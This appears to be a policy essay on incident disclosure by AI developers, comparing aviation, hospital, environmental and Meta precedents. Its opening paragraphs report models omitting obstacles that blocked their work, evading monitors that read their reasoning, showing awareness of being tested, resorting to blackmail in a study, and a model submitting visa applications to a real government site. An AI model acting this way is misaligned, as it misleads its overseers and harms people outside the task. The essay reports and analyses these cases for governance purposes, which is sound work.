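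This paper was riskier to publish than OpenAI's 2025 study of scheming, which came with a partial remedy. A developer that had become nervous about officials could easily have held the paper back until it understood the problem. But few customers use a model for safety research, so the finding may have cost OpenAI little business. The matched tasks also addressed British researchers' complaint that the blackmail study lacked a harmless comparison.

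The results for OpenAI's next models were less dramatic but more relevant to customers. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company reported that the models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), adds that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI could have described the improvements without disclosing these last two results, neither of which makes the model easier to trust.

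These publications are good evidence that the Commission's questions caused no immediate retreat from disclosure, but they cover a very short period. OpenAI's paper appeared three weeks after the questions became public, and much of the research was probably under way before then. News of the planned formal investigations came only on December 4, after all of these disclosures. A company answering a regulator's questions also has a reason to look cooperative for a while, whatever it plans to do later.

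If the investigations discourage disclosure, they will probably first change decisions that outsiders can't see. A company might search fewer old records, have lawyers edit reports more heavily, or give an organisation such as METR less access. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it was preparing records for METR, so a company that had decided against outside review in October would have had no such discovery to report in November.

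OpenAI's deadlines will make its behaviour somewhat easier to judge. If it keeps publishing reports of small incidents within six or 12 business days while the Commission is investigating it, fear of officials is probably having little effect. If the reports stop, outsiders will need access to its records to find out whether the incidents stopped too.

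## Error reporting in aviation and medicine

Anthropic and OpenAI reported their own failures in 2026 without knowing how officials would respond. Pilots and air traffic controllers have faced the same uncertainty for decades, and data from two countries show how reporting changed when governments became more lenient or harsher. Reports rose steeply in Denmark after it removed most of the punishment for people who reported their own mistakes. When the Netherlands prosecuted three controllers, reports from their colleagues fell by about half.

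### Denmark's law of 2001

Before the law, Danish pilots filed safety reports that journalists could obtain and prosecutors could use. Controllers often kept quiet about losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, because they feared punishment, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. In 2000 the chairman of the controllers' association explained the problem on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee took it up. The new law came into force in August 2001, with these main rules:

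- Pilots, controllers, certified mechanics and certified airports must report safety occurrences, and anyone who fails to do so risks a fine.
- Nobody may prosecute or discipline people over an event that they report within 72 hours.
- This immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.
- Investigators must keep the reporter's identity secret, and revealing it is an offence.

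The public cannot obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests, but the regulator publishes anonymous statistics. An employer can still retrain a controller whose report reveals a lack of skill.

The law made reporting safer and silence riskier. In the earlier calculation for AI incidents, Denmark lowered *D*, the harm from reporting, and its new fine raised *H*, the harm from being caught hiding something. It probably also raised *p*, the chance of exposure, because pilots and controllers often witness the same event and both now had to report it. When a pilot reported a controller's mistake, the controller had immunity only if he had reported it too.

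Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). That 65-fold increase exaggerates how much more candid they became. Reports of losses of separation roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Since both earlier figures are 15, nearly all the old reports were probably about losses of separation. Most of the new ones must have covered matters that controllers had not usually reported, such as technical faults and small departures from procedure.

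Danish officials stated in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) that they received 3,617 reports nationwide in 2002, about a quarter of them on air traffic control. Pilots filed over 75% more reports than under the old system. This increase is probably a better guide to the law's effect than the controllers' total, because pilots already had an established way to report.

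Several other things changed at the same time. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, wrote to every controller, held briefings, introduced electronic forms and set up a department with six investigators, who told the people who filed reports what they had found. The duty to report could also have raised the number of reports without immunity. Denmark is therefore good evidence that the whole package worked, but weaker evidence that immunity alone did.

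### The Schiphol prosecution

On December 10, 1998, in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, the crew of a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned their take-off because they saw a Boeing 747 on tow crossing the runway ahead. LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, investigated and made 23 recommendations on matters such as equipment, staffing and training. Two years after the incident, a prosecutor charged a trainee controller, the trainee's coach and an assistant with providing air traffic control dangerously.

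SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* reports that in 2001 a judge acquitted the assistant and fined the other two about $450 each, with 20 days in jail as the alternative. In 2002 a higher court found all three guilty but imposed no sentence. During the proceedings, incident reports from controllers dropped by 50%.

If the prosecution caused that drop, a very small penalty had a large effect. The prosecutor had described the case as something of a test, so other controllers had reason to think they might be next. A developer who sees officials act against a competitor could likewise care more about the precedent than the size of the penalty.

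The evidence has gaps, though. FlightGlobal wrote in 2004 that reporting had halved after the prosecution began in 2000, but LVNL (2024) dates the fall to the convictions of 2002. The figures come from LVNL, which opposed the prosecution. According to the Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024), LVNL reacted angrily and thought the state should have prosecuted the organisation instead of its employees.

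Houtman (2009), in *What Is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code*, looked for the same effect elsewhere. Houtman had served in the Dutch aviation police before joining LVNL, and wrote the thesis under Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher known for opposing the prosecution of honest mistakes. LVNL's figures showed a dip in reporting in 2001. But two Dutch airlines that had faced judicial investigations after accidents told Houtman they had seen no fall, though one said an effect might have been too small to show in its numbers. Erik Merckx of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had also seen no general fall across Europe by 2004.

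Houtman suggested that controllers may have reacted more strongly because they talk to many colleagues during a shift, while pilots work with one. If so, AI developers may react more like controllers, since there are few of them and they watch each other closely.

Houtman's interviews also showed that many things besides punishment affect reporting. Pilots and controllers seldom gave fear of prosecution as their first reason for staying silent. They also mentioned shame and inconvenient procedures. As the calculation with *p* predicts, they tended to report incidents that flight recorders or control systems would have revealed anyway.

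The Dutch later adopted their own protections. Since 2007, prosecutors have generally not pursued unintentional violations that they know about only from a mandatory report, and they may not use the report as evidence against the person who made it. Gross negligence can still be punished. Prosecutors and the aviation industry meet four times a year to discuss real cases, and LVNL itself calls the prosecutor after a serious event. LVNL says that the Netherlands has had no prosecutions in commercial aviation for more than ten years and that its staff now report very well, but it gives no new counts of reports.

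A promise of leniency may not be enough to encourage reporting if the law stays harsh. In New Zealand, prosecutors could not normally use mandatory reports, yet the aviation regulator believed many people hesitated to report. It blamed the wording of the Civil Aviation Act, which still treated carelessness as an offence.

### How the American system works

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountaintop near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

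The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It asked NASA to run the system because pilots would be reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA began taking reports in April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of what happened.
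2. NASA screens it. It passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the federal accident investigators, with the names still attached.
3. For all other reports, NASA can contact the reporter with questions. It then stamps the strip that carries the person's name and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people involved.
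5. NASA puts selected reports in a public database and sends alerts to organisations that can fix the hazards.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it may record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence as long as the person acted inadvertently, has had no violation in the past five years and can show with the receipt that they reported within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme.

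NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026) says the agency generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts.

Most of these reports reach NASA through airlines. In 2025 NASA's *Supporting Statement* estimated that airlines would forward 107,100 of about 126,000 aviation reports a year. About 85% of the reports therefore come from people who have already told their employers. NASA's neutrality still matters to pilots who don't report through an airline, and NASA believes it would lose a lot of safety data if the legal protections were removed. But the number of reports also depends on airlines that have persuaded their own staff to speak up.

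### Hospitals that admitted their errors

In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began looking for medical errors, telling patients about them and offering compensation when it was at fault. Unlike NASA, it disclosed mistakes under its own name to people who could sue.

Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation of a medical error disclosure program*, compared the system's records from 1995 to 2007, before and after the change.

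| Monthly average per 100,000 patient encounters | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims for compensation | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |

Total liability costs fell by 59%, and the typical time to settle a claim fell from about 16 months to less than a year. Kachalia and colleagues warned that they could not prove the programme was responsible. Malpractice claims fell across Michigan later in the period, and the health system employed its own doctors and controlled its own insurer, so it could make offers that many hospitals could not. The more cautious conclusion is that admitting errors did not lead to the higher total costs that a hospital's lawyers would have feared.

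Congress took a different approach in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Patient safety organisations collect and analyse reports of errors. The act makes the information that hospitals prepare for them confidential and generally keeps it out of court, but it does not protect a patient's ordinary medical record.

Twenty years later, the health department's inspector general judged in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (HHS OIG, 2025) that the programme had fallen short nationally. The inspector general found that some hospitals were reluctant to share data because they were still unsure how far the legal protection went. Hospitals also defined harm in different ways, so analysts could not easily combine their reports.

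Hospitals can fail to disclose harm because they did not notice it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* checked whether hospitals had recorded cases of harm that investigators had already identified among Medicare patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* gives the sample as 299 events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had missed 49% of the events, lower than the 86% in a 2012 study. Staff had often not regarded an event as harm or had not been expected to record it.

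Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had looked into the causes of only 17 of the 48 recorded events that investigators had enough information to follow up. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals also passed few of the events they recorded to federal and state authorities, although the law required them to report some types of harm. Immunity would do little about harm that staff never recognised. Anthropic had a related problem when its first search of its test records missed a break-in.

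### When a company reports on itself

The FAA's disclosure programme for companies is a closer parallel for AI developers than NASA's system is. The *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2023) applies to airlines and repair stations that break certain rules on hazardous materials. A company must tell the FAA within 72 hours of detecting a violation, and before the agency finds out by other means. It must stop the violation at once, agree a lasting remedy and check later that the remedy worked. If it does all this, the FAA takes no action against it. Reckless or intentional violations do not qualify, nor do violations involved in an accident. If the FAA rejects a disclosure, it can normally use everything in it as evidence.

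| Arrangement | Who reports | Who learns the reporter's identity | What the reporter gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish aviation law | Mostly individuals | Investigators, with few exceptions | Immunity from prosecution and discipline |
| NASA's system | Individuals | NASA, temporarily | No fine or suspension, on conditions |
| FAA company programme | Airlines and repair stations | The FAA | No penalty if they fix the problem |
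| Michigan programme | A health system | The patient | No immunity, but possibly fewer lawsuits |
| AI system card | A developer | Everyone | No general protection |

Removing names protects pilots because thousands of them could have written a given report. Only a few companies train frontier models, and anyone who follows AI would recognise OpenAI in a useful account of the Hugging Face breach. Legal immunity could protect a developer from a fine or a lawsuit based on its own research, but it would not prevent bad headlines, lost customers or an official calling its findings fear-mongering.

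Immunity is also harder to justify for a company, because a developer can profit from rushing its tests, whereas a pilot rarely gains from a mistake and shares the danger with the passengers. The psychologist James Reason wrote in the foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* that aviation organisations judged only around 10% of the actions contributing to bad events to be culpable. There is no obvious reason to expect the same share among commercial decisions about AI.

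Aviation also has the advantage of familiar hazards. The Danish regulator could give each profession a list of events to report, and a controller knows what a loss of separation looks like. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, did not understand the early signs of the Hugging Face breach.

Aviation's reporting systems suit the employees of AI companies better than the companies themselves. An engineer who notices a model evading its monitors could report it to an outside body, which would remove the engineer's name and could compare reports from several developers. In a small team, a manager might still guess who filed the report, so the engineer would need both confidentiality and protection from dismissal.

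For companies, the most useful idea is to penalize prompt reporting less than silence. A regulator could waive fines for developers that report quickly and fix the fault, while punishing those that hide incidents or act recklessly. The danger, as with the June order against Anthropic, is that developers would tell officials more and the public less. The FAA keeps companies' disclosures from the public, and the Danish statistics do not identify anyone. A regulator could keep the public informed by granting leniency only to developers that also publish an account of the flaw once it is safe to describe.

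The body that receives reports should also be separate from the body that punishes. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, draws this lesson from aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate. Without that separation, the paper argues, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* identifies a weakness that an independent investigator would address, which is that existing rules do not reliably ensure that anyone outside the company investigates what went wrong.

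### Proposals for AI incidents

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed the closest copy of NASA's system in January 2025. Its *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) called for a voluntary federal hub where contributors could reveal their identity only to its staff. The reporting form would allow a lot of detail but require very little, so that companies would not fear leaking sensitive information. In June that year, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed that developers and users report incidents after a model's release, and cited NASA's confidentiality and aviation's limited immunity as ways to encourage reporting. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford, made a related proposal that drew on healthcare and transport.

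The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the leading developers' industry body, argued that formal reporting should cover clearly defined incidents and that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses. This suits its members, who would keep control over what they share. But NASA's system is also voluntary, and near misses make up much of what it collects. The proposal's weak point is that information shared among developers might never reach anyone else.

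In 2026 more than 120 organisations backed SAFE, a proposal for reporting incidents that involve AI agents. It would have companies preserve detailed evidence, notify the people affected and publish findings without names. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* objects that SAFE copies aviation's paperwork without the immunity or the neutral body that make people willing to tell the truth. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, a pilot recalls mishearing an instruction to stay out of an area of airspace as permission to enter it. He reported himself because the account would go to NASA, which had "no enforcement power and no interest in assigning blame".

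The federal government has started to design its own incident-reporting process. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force put the Pentagon's Emil Michael in charge of working out how laboratories should report them.

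Michael had written the memorandum behind Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. The FAA gave its reporting system to NASA to avoid this kind of conflict of interest. Michael's process could still include firm protections, but before sending him a near-miss report, a developer would want to know whether the Pentagon could use the report against it in the next contract dispute.

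## Companies whose own research was used against them

A developer that worries about officials using its own reports against it has a precedent in Meta. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal studies of how Facebook and Instagram affected teenagers, which members of Congress used to attack the company. Five years later, Meta agreed to pay American states billions of dollars to settle a case that drew heavily on its internal research. Former employees say that after the leak, Meta's lawyers controlled what its researchers could ask and write down.

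Meta had not chosen to publish the leaked studies, so its case is weak evidence about voluntary disclosure. It is better evidence about whether companies decide to do such research at all.

### Meta's researchers after the leak

Jason Sattizahn, who had studied safety in Meta's virtual-reality products, was one of two former researchers who testified at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2025) hearing on September 9, 2025. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he wrote that researchers on sensitive subjects needed a lawyer's approval at every stage of a study, and that Meta could halt work it considered too risky and edited reports afterwards to soften or remove findings. He also wrote that Meta had recordings and notes destroyed, and that it made outside contractors hold reports of harm to users so that it could claim not to know about them.

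In Sattizahn's first VR studies, 44% of users reported experiencing some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, including rudeness (39%) and physical sexual advances (14%). Meta then removed questions about psychological and emotional harm from the research. According to Sattizahn, the company didn't "want" the answers because it had decided they were too "risky" to know.

The other witness had led research on children's safety in VR. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she wrote that Meta told her not to investigate the kinds of harm children were experiencing, so she could not tell the senators how common those harms were. A federal privacy law limits what an online service can do once it knows a user is under 13. Savage said that if Meta had acknowledged these users, it would have had to remove them, which would have reduced the user numbers it gave shareholders. In 2023 the company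 said it had no record of large numbers of underage VR users. Savage said it had no record because it had deliberately avoided collecting the data.

She also said the lawyers' scrutiny increased so much that in 2023 she probably could not have published her own reports from the first half of 2022.

Meta denied the allegations, and a spokesperson called them "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" (Serino, *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee*). Both witnesses were openly hostile to the company, and lawyers can have legitimate reasons to review studies of children.

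But later evidence supports part of their account. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, documents made public in October 2026 show that Meta had rebuffed internal efforts to study teenagers' health and had set a goal of getting academics to "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to a decline in mental health. The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor was more worried by other passages, and argued in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (2026) that the documents contain explicit plans for design bias, in which a company influences the findings through its choice of studies.

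In August 2026, a senior data analyst at Meta told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't release its user research. He said the leak of Meta's research had shown him the danger that it would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented", according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Anthropic could have made the same argument after the headlines about blackmail, but it continued to publish.

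Outside pressure also did some good. Meta bought its VR business in 2014 but had nobody dedicated to studying whether its VR software was safe for children until Savage took that job in 2022, after the leak. She also said the company built VR parental controls only under pressure from regulators. The same hostility may therefore have led Meta to begin some research and then to restrict it.

Eight days after the hearing, a group of senators demanded all of Meta's internal research on safety risks to children under 13, according to *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025). The request was reasonable, but a company that had cut survey questions about these risks would have less to hand over than one that had kept them.

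### The trials of 2026

Meta's research reached several courts the following year.

| Case | Main complaint | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | Meta failed to protect minors and misled the public about safety | $375 million from a jury, then $567 million from a judge |
| Los Angeles | Meta and YouTube were negligent | $6 million for one young woman |
| Tennessee | Meta concealed harm to teenagers' mental health | Settlement |
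| Coalition of states | Meta designed harmful features and misled users about the risks | Proposed settlement of up to $18 billion |

The New Mexico and Los Angeles juries gave their verdicts in the same week of March (Harvard Gazette, 2026). The Los Angeles plaintiff alleged that she had become hooked on the services as a child (ABA Journal, *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*). In August the New Mexico judge added the larger sum after ruling that Meta had contributed to a "public nuisance" (Gil, 2026, *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*). Under the states' settlement, Meta is to pay about $12.7 billion over ten years. According to Scientific American, it will pay a further $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar limits and match the money.

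According to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages. They had obtained these through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. In Tennessee, the attorney general told the jury that employees had learned of the harm from a systematic research programme but that the public "warning never came" (Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*). Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta had restricted access to one of its largest studies of young Instagram users and had not published the findings (Dinzeo's *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*, 2026).

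*Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) puts Meta's recent penalties and settlements at $42 billion. Of that, $25 billion is a penalty for misleading users about privacy in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, so the total overstates what Meta's research on teenagers cost the company. Meta has said it expects to win an appeal.

After the March verdicts, several commentators warned that companies would study harm less. Eberly, in *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, described the worry that AI companies may stop openly examining harm to users if courts treat the studies as liabilities. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said the company's researchers had once worked with relative freedom but no longer seemed to (Tech Defused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*).

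These warnings are plausible, but the verdicts cannot have caused the restrictions that Sattizahn and Savage described, because both had left Meta by the end of 2024. The leak, the reaction in Congress and the prospect of lawsuits are more likely causes.

A company lawyer could also draw the opposite lesson from the trials. Tennessee and New Mexico objected to the difference between what Meta knew and what it told the public. Meta could have narrowed that difference by publishing its studies, or at least making fewer reassuring statements. Doing no studies would also have narrowed it, but the states might then have argued that Meta should have known about the harm.

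Under the states' settlement, Meta gains less by avoiding research because outsiders will investigate the same questions anyway. An independent auditor will check that the company keeps its promises, and a new foundation will study teenagers' well-being online.

A legal duty to report risks does not guarantee full disclosure. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* compared the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok had to publish under European law with internal documents from the American lawsuits. It found a consistent gap between the companies' public claims about safety and their own data.

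### Do lawsuits make companies say less?

Meta is a single company with unusually determined opponents. Accounting researchers have studied how lawsuits affect disclosure at much larger groups of companies, but they measured earnings forecasts and similar announcements, not safety findings.

Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior*, compared what companies disclosed before and after 827 shareholder class actions over their disclosures, brought between 1996 and 2005. After being sued, the companies gave investors less information, even though many had been accused of telling investors too little or misleading them. Rogers and Van Buskirk concluded that being sued encourages companies to cut statements they could later be held accountable for.

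Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, accepted that the disclosures had become less precise but questioned how much this showed. One difficulty is that shareholders usually sue after a share price has collapsed. Such a company may struggle to predict its own earnings, and would probably issue fewer forecasts even if nobody had sued.

Researchers can avoid this problem by studying changes in the law, which affect companies whether or not they are in trouble. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that shields companies from liability for their forecasts if they meet certain conditions, such as including meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. In *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) followed 523 computer hardware,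 software and pharmaceutical companies. In the first year under the new law, more of them issued earnings or sales forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger at companies that had faced a greater risk of lawsuits, which suggests that the law was a cause. But technology companies were doing well in those years, and managers like to forecast good news, so some of the increase may have come from good results rather than the law.

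*Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* reports a similar result for derivative lawsuits, in which a shareholder sues on a company's behalf, usually against its own directors. Many American states made these suits harder to bring by requiring shareholders to ask the board to act first. The states did this in different years, so the researchers could compare companies already affected with those not yet affected. After the change, companies issued more earnings forecasts, filed more voluntary reports with the securities regulator and wrote longer discussions of their results. The increase came mainly from companies with a higher risk of such suits and more uncertain businesses.

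Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei (2019) found the reverse in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*. They used three legal events that raised or lowered the risk of lawsuits for some companies but not others, and compared how the two groups' earnings forecasts changed. Companies issued forecasts more often when the risk rose and less often when it fell. Most of the change was in forecasts of bad news.

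These results can all be true, because shareholders can sue a company for what it said or for what it failed to say. If a company forecasts a profit of $1 a share and later reports 60 cents, investors who relied on the forecast have a reason to sue. If the company had expected 60 cents and said nothing, they could accuse it of hiding bad news. An early warning would weaken both complaints. A higher risk of lawsuits should therefore discourage optimistic forecasts and encourage early warnings, so the total number of forecasts may rise or fall.

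How a legal change affects disclosure depends largely on which lawsuits it affects. The state laws on derivative suits mostly protected directors, and may have left companies with just as much reason to warn investors early. Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough (2002) found a similar split when they compared the United States with Canada, where companies face fewer lawsuits. Canadian companies issued more forecasts overall, but American managers were relatively more likely to issue one when earnings were falling.

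Companies can also keep disclosing bad news but time it to do them less harm. Furchtgott and Partnoy's *Disclosure Strategies and Shareholder Litigation Risk* examined more than 1,600 companies listed in the United States between 2003 and 2009. Some managers announced corrections to past accounts together with other news, apparently to reduce the risk of lawsuits. This makes it harder for shareholders to prove that the correction made the share price fall, as a 2005 Supreme Court decision requires. AI developers also publish embarrassing findings during product launches, though they have better reasons for the timing.

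The closest equivalent to an optimistic forecast in a system card is a reassurance, such as Anthropic's judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was "very low". An admission that a model deceives its users is more like an early warning. The studies suggest that developers who feared lawsuits from people harmed by their models would write fewer reassurances but might well publish more admissions. Hostile officials create different incentives because they attack admissions and rarely complain about reassurances.

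### Juries and companies that had analysed the risk

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion to six people burned when their car's fuel tank exploded. The jurors had seen a 1973 memo in which an engineer calculated how much deaths in fuel fires cost the company per car. The judge later reduced the award to about $1.2 billion, but writing the calculation down still seemed to have made matters much worse for the company.

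The economist Kip Viscusi tested how jurors react to a company that has analyzed a risk in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000). He gave nearly 500 people eligible for jury service written accounts of a car company that sold vehicles with a dangerous fault. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save and had decided against the change. In another, it had done no such analysis. The mock jurors tended to punish the company more when it had done the analysis.

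The company also fared worse when it had placed a higher value on each life. This is perverse, since a company that uses a higher value will pay for more safety improvements. Viscusi attributed the result to jurors taking the company's figure as a starting point and awarding a larger sum to make sure the award punished the company.

The experiment was limited because participants read short summaries and did not debate a verdict with other jurors. More importantly, the company in these stories had studied the danger and then sold the car without the improvement. The participants were at least partly angry that it had put a monetary value on lives and chosen not to spend the money to protect them. A developer that finds a danger and adds safeguards is in a much better position, as Anthropic was when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection.

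Even so, a developer's lawyers might reasonably worry about an internal document that estimates how many people a known weakness will harm. AI safety depends on such estimates because no developer can remove every risk. According to Olson, legal experts think AI companies lack the protection that American law gives websites for what their users post, because a model produces its own content. The companies could face ordinary claims over defective products, in which records of internal warnings and tests would count as evidence.

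### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried to make it safer for companies to look for their own violations. Under a policy introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000, a company can avoid the part of a fine that reflects how serious the violation was if it finds the violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. If the company found the violation by chance, the EPA takes 75% off that part of the fine. The EPA can still claim any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

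The discount doesn't apply to repeated violations or to those that caused serious harm, and a company can't claim it if the agency is already investigating. The EPA also promises not to start an investigation by asking for a company's audit reports. This addresses the fear that looking for problems will give officials a list of offences.

The evidence on the policy is mixed. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies reported were usually minor compared with those the EPA discovered itself, and many concerned missing paperwork. It is unclear from the reports alone whether companies had few serious violations to report or preferred to keep quiet about them.

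*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them, taken action against them or singled out their industry for closer attention. Leniency therefore seems to have worked best where companies thought the government might catch them. In the earlier calculation for AI incidents, a lower *D* makes reporting more attractive, but a company still has little reason to report if *p*, the chance of exposure, is close to zero.

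Facilities that report their own violations may gain more than a smaller fine. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found that they were less likely to face an inspection in the near future. This reward is sensible if honest companies also run cleaner plants, but risky if a company can keep inspectors away from a leaking tank by reporting a missing form. An AI regulator that went easier on developers with a good record of reporting would need to check how serious the reported incidents were.

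### Knowing, telling and hiding

These cases involve penalties for different things, and a company can avoid some of them more easily than others.

| What brings the penalty | Example | Can a company escape it by not looking? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing about a danger and not acting | Higher damages after an internal risk analysis | Often, unless a court asks what it should have known | Faster repairs or less research |
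| Telling people something | A lawsuit over a forecast that proved wrong | Usually, but it can also just say nothing | Fewer and vaguer statements |
| Hiding what it knows | The claim that Meta misled the public | Partly, since it has no findings to hide | More disclosure, or less research |

Officials who accuse a developer of fear-mongering are penalising it for disclosing a risk. This discourages publication but gives the developer no legal reason to avoid learning about risks, since it can still do the research privately. Penalties for knowing about a risk are more dangerous because they can prevent the research itself, as in economists' models of companies that avoid testing.

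The strength of this effect depends largely on how much it costs to fix the problem. As an invented example, suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its product has a serious fault. Testing for the fault is free, and repairing it would cost $150 million. Leaving it unrepaired would cost the company $100 million in damages, which is less than the harm the fault does because many victims never sue. If the company tests the product, finds the fault and does nothing, a jury will add $200 million to those damages.

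| Choice | Cost if the fault exists | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $100 million | $30 million |
| Test and repair | $150 million | $45 million |
| Test and do nothing | $300 million | $90 million |

The company is better off not testing. If the repair cost only $80 million, the expected cost of testing and repairing would be $24 million, and the company would want to know about the fault. The threat of punishment for knowing about a problem therefore mainly discourages research into problems that are expensive to fix. Savage's account of underage VR users fits this, because the remedy was removing customers.

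A court can change the result by punishing companies that should have tested. If it added a $100 million penalty for ignoring an obvious danger, the expected cost of not testing would rise to $60 million, and testing and repairing would become the cheapest choice. This works only if the court can tell which dangers were obvious. Many parents would think to ask whether strangers approach children in VR, but few people in 2024 would have thought to test whether an AI assistant might blackmail an engineer.

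AI developers still need to test models' knowledge of hacking or weapons to choose safeguards, but they could more easily avoid studying the effects of long chatbot conversations on lonely or very young users. Eberly notes that AI companies are studying how their models behave, but that much less is public about how the products affect people in everyday use. He also relays researchers' warning that companies may focus on technical questions and pay less attention to the effects on people, especially children. A company can sell a chatbot without surveying its teenage users, and such a survey could produce findings that are expensive to act on.

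Publishing a finding can both hurt and help a developer in court. A system card gives plaintiffs test results they would otherwise have to obtain through discovery, and it proves that the developer knew about the danger. But it also makes it much harder to argue that the developer hid anything, an accusation that was central to the cases against Meta. A developer that has already done the research may therefore be safer if it publishes the result and records how it responded. Destroying the evidence is riskier because American courts can punish a company for getting rid of documents when it expects a lawsuit.

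The 1995 rule protects predictions, but a safe harbour for AI findings would have to protect test results, such as how often a model resorts to blackmail. Congress could keep such results out of court altogether, but people harmed by a model would then lose some of their best evidence, as the states would have in their case against Meta. Lowering penalties for companies that report and repair a fault, as the EPA does, would leave that evidence available.

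## Laws that require developers to disclose

California has required frontier developers to publish risk information since January 1, 2026, under its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the European Union has its AI Act, with a code of practice on how to comply. A legal duty should make official attitudes matter less. A developer can't quietly drop a required report, and if its rivals have to report too, it won't look dangerous just for being the only one to disclose. These laws cover tests for catastrophic danger, but few of the misalignment findings that officials have attacked.

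### What goes to the public and what goes to officials

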